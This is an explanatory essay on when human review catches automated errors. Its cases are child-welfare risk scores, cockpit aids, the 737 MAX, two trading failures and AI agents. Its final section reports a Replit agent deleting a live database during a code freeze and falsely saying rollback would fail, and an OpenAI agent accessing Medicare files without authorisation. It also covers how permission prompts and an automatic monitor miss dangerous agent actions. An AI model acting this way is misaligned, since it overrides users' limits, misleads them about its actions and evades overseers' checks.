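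Some of the apparent corrections may also have come from workers who would have made the same decision without the tool. A worker who never looked at the score would still have investigated more of the underestimated families, because their histories really were worse. Even before the tool existed, workers more often investigated families with higher corrected scores. However, the increase from 58% to 71% among the highest-risk cases suggests that the staff did use the tool.

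Whether the worker corrected the score or ignored it makes no difference to the child, but it matters for finding the fault. Staff made up for many individual errors, but this did not alert the county to their common cause, and the glitch lasted longer than Michigan's automatic fraud findings did. A sudden rise in overrides can reveal a new fault, but this one apparently dated from the launch, so the county had no fault-free period to compare it with.

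### Racial disparities if the tool had decided alone

In the paper behind the GroupLens summary, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) concluded that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial gap in investigations than the workers did. The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated their calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They estimated that if the tool had decided alone, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

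This version of the tool would have led to more children being investigated overall, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Fogliato and colleagues kept the total rate the same and still found a larger gap for the tool. With the tool, 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of other referrals would have been investigated, compared with 62% and 53% for the workers.

A smaller disparity doesn't by itself mean better decisions, and the workers' decisions showed a similar disparity before the tool was introduced. The workers seem to have avoided adding the tool's disparity to their own, largely by continuing to weigh factors other than the score.

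In the original analysis of the same data, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. An investigation can also change what happens to a child, which makes it hard to check a prediction against the outcome.

### Field experiments with working scores

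Two randomised experiments have since tested whether scores of this kind improve decisions when the tool works as intended. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. For the rest, they decided as usual.

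Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had reported a 29% reduction in a January 2025 draft. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also slightly lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

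Surprisingly, the teams did this without investigating more families overall, or more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, because the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits for harm than uninvestigated children in the control group.

The score did not reflect the new allegation because the tool could not use the text of incoming reports. It mostly summarised the family's past contact with child protection, so the team had to combine it with information from the call. When a score was available, the discussion notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether something was new or had happened before. The score helped most in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers could think more about what had changed because they had the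 family's history in one number.

The experiment could not directly test whether the county would have done better to follow the score automatically, because the law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the child's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, including that children below that cutoff would have been no worse off without a visit. Workers who had the scores still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference was within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that workers with scores do better than full automation, but it suggests that the county would have gained little by removing the workers.

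They also examined a rule, somewhat like Allegheny's mandatory label, that would require an investigation when a child's score was above a high threshold. Among children with the top score of 20 whom the teams had not investigated, those in the control group later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams had the tool, the difference was only 0.1 standard deviations. Forced investigations might have helped teams who couldn't see the score, but would have added little for those who could.

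The second experiment, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Those children's cases account for most of the change in decisions. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The score seems to have directed help towards high-scoring children here, which it did not do in Colorado. But later referrals are an imperfect measure of harm, since Grimon and Mills found no significant change in them even though hospital visits fell.

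Neither experiment deliberately gave workers wrong scores, but in Colorado, teams tried and failed to look up the score for 11% of the children in the group meant to have scores. Those children's later outcomes were similar to the control group's. The teams had gone back to deciding without a score, as they still did every day for the control group. A county that had handed the decision to software would have needed people ready to take over, or the referrals would have had to wait.

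## Cockpits: information, commands and automatic control

When the Colorado teams had no score, they could still read the family's records. A pilot with a faulty aid has much less time, because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew work out what is wrong. It therefore matters whether the aid shows pilots what is happening, tells them what to do, or does it for them.

Simulator experiments have compared giving pilots information with giving them instructions. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 add automatic action to this comparison, because on each flight one faulty sensor set off both a false warning and a false automatic command.

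### Ice on the wing or ice on the tail

Ice can make a wing or tail stall, meaning it abruptly loses lift. When the wing stalls, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. When the tail stalls, the nose drops, and the pilot usually has to pull back and retract the flaps. These responses are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one stall for the other can make the stall worse.

Pilots often have little information about ice on their aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, surveyed pilots at nine regional airlines, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. Only about 6% of the surveys came back, but however many pilots rely on looking, it doesn't work at night or for ice on the tail.

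The researchers were designing a system that would work out the effect of ice from the way the aircraft was flying. One of them, Sarter, worked with Schroeder to test two ways of presenting its conclusions (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001). A status display automated only the analysis, showing where the ice had formed and leaving the response to the pilot. A command display also automated most of the choice of action by showing the pilot which response to make.

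Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had the status display and one had the command display. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to land in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so the pilots had some evidence of icing apart from the aids. The aids were right 70% of the time.

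Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time when they had an aid that was right, and 89% of the time when it was wrong. Bragg and colleagues do not report these rates separately for each display, but Sarter and Schroeder found that when the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either display than with no aid. The drop in performance was larger with the command display, and also larger when pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition.

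By these figures, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in roughly 39% of cases (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), compared with 30% for pilots on their own. To break even, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time. This assumes the two stall rates would stay the same, but they might not. Pilots who rarely saw the aid fail would probably trust it more, and so do even worse when it did.

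Nobody let the aid fly the aircraft, so we can only guess how it would have done. Suppose an automatic system had acted on the same diagnoses, stalling whenever they were wrong and never when they were right. It would have stalled 30% of the time, no better than the unaided pilots but better than the aided ones. A real system would not fit these assumptions exactly. Still, when the aid gave wrong information, the aided pilots avoided a stall in only 11% of cases, so they did little to guard against its errors.

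The experiment was small, and the 89% figure may come from few approaches, since eight stalls in nine would produce it. But the gap between 18% and 89% is so large that it would probably remain in a bigger experiment, and a later meta-analysis of the degree of automation found the same pattern.

The status display probably did less damage because the pilot still had to choose a response. A pilot told that the tail is icing may notice, while deciding what to do, that the shaking is in the airframe rather than the controls. Pilots can follow an instruction without thinking about where the ice is.

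But that extra step takes time. Bragg and colleagues still prefer a command display when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even though some of its commands will be wrong. They favour a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has longer to decide. These recommendations conflict in a stall close to the ground, where the pilot must respond at once and a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Their design also continuously showed how reliable the system was, which could help pilots decide when to doubt it.

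### Flight plans and the first suggestion

A poor suggestion can also mislead people who aren't rushed. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning tool. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. Another version also let the pilot set limits, such as how much turbulence to accept, and searched for a route within them. The most automated version proposed its own route at the start.

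The program's picture of the weather was incomplete, so some of its proposals were poor. Pilots could draw any route they liked, but those who saw a proposal early tended to explore fewer alternatives, and some accepted a poor route that they might have rejected if they had started with the map.

This problem is different from a reviewer being too timid to overrule a machine. A simple remedy may be to delay the suggestion until the person has looked at the problem. Allegheny's call workers, for example, saw the scores only after the call, but a delay is less practical for a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall.

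### One sensor, a warning and an automatic command

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if the angle becomes too steep. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose to measure it. When the left sensor shows an angle close to a stall, a motor shakes the captain's control column. The right sensor triggers the same warning on the first officer's column. This device, the stick shaker, warns the pilots but does not move the aircraft.

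Boeing also gave the MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The system was added to make the aircraft handle acceptably at steep angles of attack. Boeing treated MCAS as automation that pilots would supervise, although neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned it.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the original version of MCAS, which could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It took the angle of attack from a single sensor, the one on the same side as the active flight computer. The left computer was active first after the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. A faulty left sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on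 one flight but not on the next.

Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But doing so reset the system, and if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. With a sensor stuck at a false reading, this happened after each correction. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to balance each time.

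Pilots of earlier 737s were also used to being able to interrupt any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the column. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active.

Boeing had meant every MAX to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its pilots never saw the alert.

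### The Lion Air flight that landed

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults with the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta with 182 passengers.

The captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. At about 400 feet, a message showed that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The captain held the nose up and kept take-off thrust instead of reacting as if the aircraft were stalling. He compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. He then checked a standby instrument, which confirmed that his display was wrong.

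He could reject the warning because he had information that the stick shaker did not use. The warning was frightening and persistent, but it did not change the aircraft's flight path while he checked.

MCAS began to act after the crew had raised the flaps and the autopilot had disengaged. A third pilot, travelling in a spare cockpit seat, noticed that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the control column heavy and, after three automatic movements of the stabiliser, said it was too heavy to hold back. The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency in which the stabiliser moves without a command from the crew, and cut power to its motor with two switches.

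About eight minutes after take-off, the captain cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. When he restored it a few minutes later, the automatic movements returned almost immediately, and he cut it again. For the rest of the flight the pilots moved the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. They could stop MCAS without knowing about it, as long as they recognised that something was moving the stabiliser and that they could switch off the motor.

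The captain then did much less well at passing on what he had learned. He told the engineer in Jakarta about the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a related warning light, but not about the stick shaker or the switches. His written report to the airline mentioned that the automatic trim was running in the wrong direction, but the safety department acknowledged the report only at about 8:30 the next morning, after the aircraft had crashed.

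According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the Indonesian investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults. As in Allegheny, people made up for a fault without finding its cause, so although the pilots saved one flight, the sensor stayed in place for the next.

### Lion Air 610

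The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The captain had flu, and the airline had called the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not on his schedule. The stick shaker started two seconds after the first officer called for the captain to raise the nose, and messages soon appeared showing that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

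About two minutes into the flight the flaps came fully up, and MCAS automatically pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain asked for some flap again and corrected with his trim switches. MCAS could not activate with the flaps out, but neither pilot is likely to have known why the problem had eased. Less than three minutes later the flaps came up again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of the change.

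KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots from then until the crash. The nose-down commands came about every fifteen seconds for six and a half minutes. Between commands, the captain usually returned the stabiliser to a reasonable position.

Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He could not find it at first, then read it aloud while controllers gave the aircraft a series of new headings. The checklist dealt with a real symptom of the bad sensor but not the stabiliser, and neither pilot cut the power to the stabiliser's motor.

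Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its *continuous* unwanted movement, but this usual idea of a runaway may not have helped the crew. The movement stopped each time the captain pressed his switch and began again a few seconds later. The pilots could easily have thought the aircraft needed a lot of trimming, although the wheels beside their seats, which turn whenever the stabiliser moves, were a clue.

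After more than twenty of these cycles, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline does not record him explaining how much he had been correcting. The first officer made shorter corrections. In the last minute they totalled about ten seconds, while the automatic nose-down movement totalled more than twenty. MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches could with the flaps up.

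The force on the first officer's column rose from 65 to 82 and then 93 pounds. Certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull in the flight conditions they cover. The first officer said the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller about altitude, answered that it was okay. The recording ended one minute after the first officer had taken control, and everyone on board died.

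The captain's corrections delayed the accident by several minutes, during which someone could have cut the power. But the system depended on a person repeating the same correction indefinitely, and the protection ended soon after he passed the task to someone else.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Pilots could know more about MCAS by the time of the second accident because, according to the American investigators at the NTSB, Boeing had given information about it to all MAX operators four months earlier. The accident flight, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, its left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees, while the right showed 15.3. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off the left sensor.

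The left stick shaker started and continued until near the end of the flight. After the autopilot disengaged, MCAS gave four nose-down commands, and three of them moved the stabiliser. The crew used the electric trim switches to counter the nose-down trim. They then followed the runaway-stabiliser procedure and cut power to the stabiliser trim motor, as the Lion Air captain had done on the flight that landed.

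This time the manual trim did not work, most likely because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressing on its tail made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigators, includes simulator and test-rig assessments of the forces on the wheel.

Cutting the power stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric switches that the pilots needed to reverse the nose-down trim MCAS had already applied. The aircraft remained nose-heavy. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim was working again, and a last automatic command pushed the nose down. The crew could not recover, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

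Halting a machine helps only if it stops in a safe state. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight could turn the wheel after cutting the power, but the Ethiopian crew, who also cut the power, apparently could not.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sensors | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| False stall warning | About 96 minutes | Most of an 11-minute flight | Most of a 6-minute flight |
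| Automatic nose-down commands | At least 3 before the crew first cut the power | At least 26 | 4, of which 3 moved the stabiliser |
| Did the crew cut the power? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could they know about MCAS? | No | No | Boeing had informed airlines |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

### How much did the false warnings contribute?

The warnings, as well as the automatic commands, added to the crews' difficulties. The captain of the flight that landed described panic, mental pressure and difficulty communicating over the noise of the stick shaker. On Lion Air 610, the first officer turned to a checklist because of the false speed readings, but it could not solve the main problem. KNKT concluded that the many alerts, the radio calls and the repeated MCAS commands together made the aircraft harder for the crew to control.

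The foreign investigators of the Ethiopian crash made a similar point. The French bureau, BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of how the crew performed before MCAS activated, when they faced only the false warnings and readings. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* places inappropriate crew actions in the chain of events between the sensor damage and the activation of MCAS. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) calls such public disagreement between investigators rare.

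There is good evidence, though, that crews can usually survive the warning on its own. After the Lion Air captain first cut the power, the stick shaker continued for almost an hour and a half, and the aircraft still landed. The same aircraft had the same sensor fault on the next morning's flight. The crews differed, and the earlier one had a third pilot to help, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the earlier flight shows that the false warning did not make the aircraft unflyable.

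Boeing's records, which KNKT reproduces, also suggest that crews had often coped with a stick shaker warning when nothing was pushing the nose down at the same time. They list 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a stick shaker activated, only one of them on a MAX. Twenty-one returned to the airport, three diverted, five continued to their destination, and investigators could not determine what the remaining crew decided. The list leaves out Lion Air 610, so it may exclude all crashes, and it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

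The false warnings probably did most harm by making the automatic error harder to catch. The same sensor that caused the dangerous movement also triggered noise and misleading messages just as the pilots needed to diagnose the problem. A common-cause error can therefore impair both the automation and the people meant to correct it.

Boeing's safety assessment had not allowed for this combination. Its engineers tested unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and found that pilots could counter it by pulling on the column and could use the trim switches to relieve the force. They classed the hazard as "major", below the most serious categories. Boeing argued that pilots would readily notice the moving wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column. But the simulator conditions were much easier than those the real crews faced. American investigators pointed out in 2019 that the tests had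 not reproduced the stick shaker and the other alerts that a bad sensor would cause.

### The repair

The accidents led to a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Designing the correction and satisfying the regulators took far longer than copying it to every aircraft. The new version changes what happens after a sensor fails:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. The differences on the accident flights were about 21 and 59 degrees, so MCAS would have stayed off. A bad sensor now leads to a missing function instead of a wrong action.
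- MCAS can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, the crew would face one unwanted movement and could correct it without setting off another.
- Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always keep control by pulling on the column. This reduces the harm from a single error and gives the crew time to find its cause.
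- The alert for disagreeing sensors now works on every aircraft, whether or not the airline has bought the optional display. Crews can notice the fault sooner, and engineers have a better idea of what to repair.

Regulators also required new procedures and simulator training, so pilots now know what they are supervising. This should help them catch more failures, but the first three changes are valuable because they work even if the pilots are slow or confused.

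If the two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so its safest response is to stop. If ice froze both at the same false angle, they would agree and MCAS could still act. The limits on repetition and movement are there partly for such cases.

Replacing MCAS with an on-screen message would have avoided the automatic dives, but a message could not have made the control column heavier as the nose rose, as Boeing wanted. Switching MCAS off after a fault is acceptable because pilots can fly the MAX without it and rarely reach the steep angles for which Boeing designed it. Switching off would not be a gentle failure for an automatic system that the aircraft needed at every moment.

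## Trading orders and AI agents: errors that execute faster than people check

Switching off a faulty system is not always safe in flight, but it usually is in stock trading, because a trading program does no further damage once it stops. However, the program may make millions of trades before anyone decides to stop it.

In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through trades that nobody had approved. In 2022, a Citigroup trader approved a mistaken order twice, but automatic limits blocked most of it. Similar failures now happen outside finance with AI agents, programs that use a language model to run commands and use websites on their own.

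### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges without anyone approving them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight, explains what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

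The fault began years earlier. Until 2003 Knight used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. The code stayed on the servers after 2003, and in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight added new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so Knight had to remove the old code from every server. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

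The programme started on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The first emails gave staff almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it had to buy back.

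At the market opening, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed that limit within a second. Passing it did not stop the trading, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

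Knight's technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Disconnecting SMARS would have been easier than repairing it, but Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect it.

Having a person approve each customer's order would not have helped, because the 212 orders were correct. The error came later, in trades made much too fast for anyone to approve. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. A computer could easily have done this, and another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete.

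### The cost of each minute

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

The real saving would probably have been larger, because the failed repair made the problem worse partway through and Knight probably lost less per minute before then. Knight would also have had about $740 million of unwanted positions to unwind instead of $6.65 billion, and smaller positions are easier to unwind without moving the price. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's own trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

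People may need more than five minutes to find a fault like this one, but an automatic limit can stop the trading before anyone knows the cause. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. In October 2011 another desk lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. Knight then changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after its first trade, but did not consider whether its other systems needed something similar.

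### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's trade. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth about $7,700, and created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

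Before continuing, the trader checked a field that normally displayed the order's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field read −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who expected 58 million. The correct total appeared elsewhere on the screen, but the trader didn't check there.

A box then appeared with a list of 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. The warning about the total value was at the bottom, and because market data was missing, it showed only that the system could not find the figure. As with the 737 MAX's faulty sensor, missing data had affected both the operation and the warning meant to protect it. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A second box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

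The selling started at 08:56:40, and a major index of European shares soon fell by just over 4%. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's work. The system should have shown a positive position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

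### What the warnings did and what the blocks did

Citigroup's order system had soft blocks, which traders could override, and hard blocks, which they could not. The list of 711 warnings mixed 65 hard blocks in with the soft ones.

| Safeguard | Type | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| List of 711 warnings | Advisory, apart from the hard blocks | None through the soft warnings |
| Final box showing $196 billion | Advisory | None |
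| Hard blocks at order entry | Automatic | 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Rejections for missing data and closed markets | Automatic | 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | Automatic | 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 284 alerts to a monitoring desk | Advisory | None |
| Trader's check of the risk system | Human | The orders still trading |

The automatic controls stopped orders worth $418 billion, or 94% of the total, although selling under those orders had already begun. The advisory warnings did not stop any orders. A person had to stop the 42 orders that the automatic controls left, which were worth $24.6 billion, more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

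The trader had time to do so because the trading algorithm was spreading the sale over the rest of the day. It still sold about $100 million a minute, not far below the $148 million a minute at which Knight's unwanted positions grew. Citigroup lost less partly because its error lasted 14 minutes, while Knight's lasted 45. The trader could recognise the order and knew how to cancel it, but Knight's staff were looking for a fault they didn't understand.

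The people whose job was to watch for such errors did much worse. The usual monitoring staff were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not pass on the 284 alerts about very large orders. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts the team was meant to receive. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

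A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but nobody had added it in London. Knight had similarly missed a server. One correction can fix every copy of a program only if someone installs it everywhere.

A hard limit guards against human mistakes, as automatic braking does for drivers. It works best against very large ones. After the error, Citigroup gave London the same $4 billion limit, which is about 69 times the intended order. A trader who added one zero to that order, creating a $580 million basket, would probably still get only a warning. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also block more genuine orders.

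Firms can also loosen a limit and forget to review it. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved by a set percentage after the order arrived. The firm raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 error. The FCA found that the 5% setting would have suspended more of the orders.

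### Replit's agent and the deleted database

AI agents can also have soft or hard limits. If an agent's only limit is a written instruction to wait for approval, the arrangement may look like decision support but behave like full automation.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service with an AI agent that writes and runs software. He posted that the agent had deleted his company's entire live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent had directions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them. The agent was still able to delete data without following those directions.

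Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin, at first, that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. He recovered the data anyway, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that the rollback had worked after all. If he had believed the agent, he might have treated a temporary loss as permanent. The agent also said it had "panicked", an explanation that several news outlets repeated. Since it had just been wrong about the rollback, its account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

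Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a test version could not delete live data. Replit also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. According to Tom's Hardware, the company promised that a code freeze would hold in future. These changes are closer to Citigroup's hard blocks than to its warnings, because they do not depend on the agent following an instruction.

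### The Medicare portal, from June to September 2026

Lemkin discovered the deletion quickly, but the Australian government received its first warning nearly three months after an agent accessed its files without authorisation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

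| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the files, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

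These delays had different causes. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, far too many for people to have approved each action or even watched each run. But the next 29 days of delay came after its security team knew about the incident. OpenAI's email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia checked once a day, and staff took almost 36 hours to see it. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

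Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

If OpenAI is right, the incident did less immediate damage than Replit's agent did, but it was harder to reverse in one respect. A backup can restore a deleted database, but it can't undo the exposure of an agency's files once someone else's computer has read them, so it would not have helped patients if the agent had reached their records.

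### What a 97% approval rate shows

The obvious safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to request approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

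A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless requests that seem unnecessary. Another user reads nothing and rejects 30 at random. Both users approve 97% of requests, but the first catches all the dangerous ones, while the second catches 3% of them on average.

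Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they don't approve everything by habit. But people can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure how much more attention they pay to plans.

Measuring attention requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted one in each session of a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. Partway through the session, it replaced the on-screen text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%).

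Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, but people who click through quickly also get to their fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have contained more of the careless testers.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command destroyed something, so developers protecting their own work may be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and people often take more care when watched. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that a permission request can fail badly as a safeguard, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands.

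### An automatic check instead of a person

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This is full automation with an automatic safeguard. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers would have added very little to this check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, which is even lower than their overall catch rate. If every command had needed approval from both, 110 would still have got through. However, testers who saw only the few hard cases might have looked at them more carefully.

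Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that it can safely interrupt users less often. Its earlier tests gave less favorable results for the automatic check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Its false override rate was low, at 0.4% of ordinary actions in a separate test.

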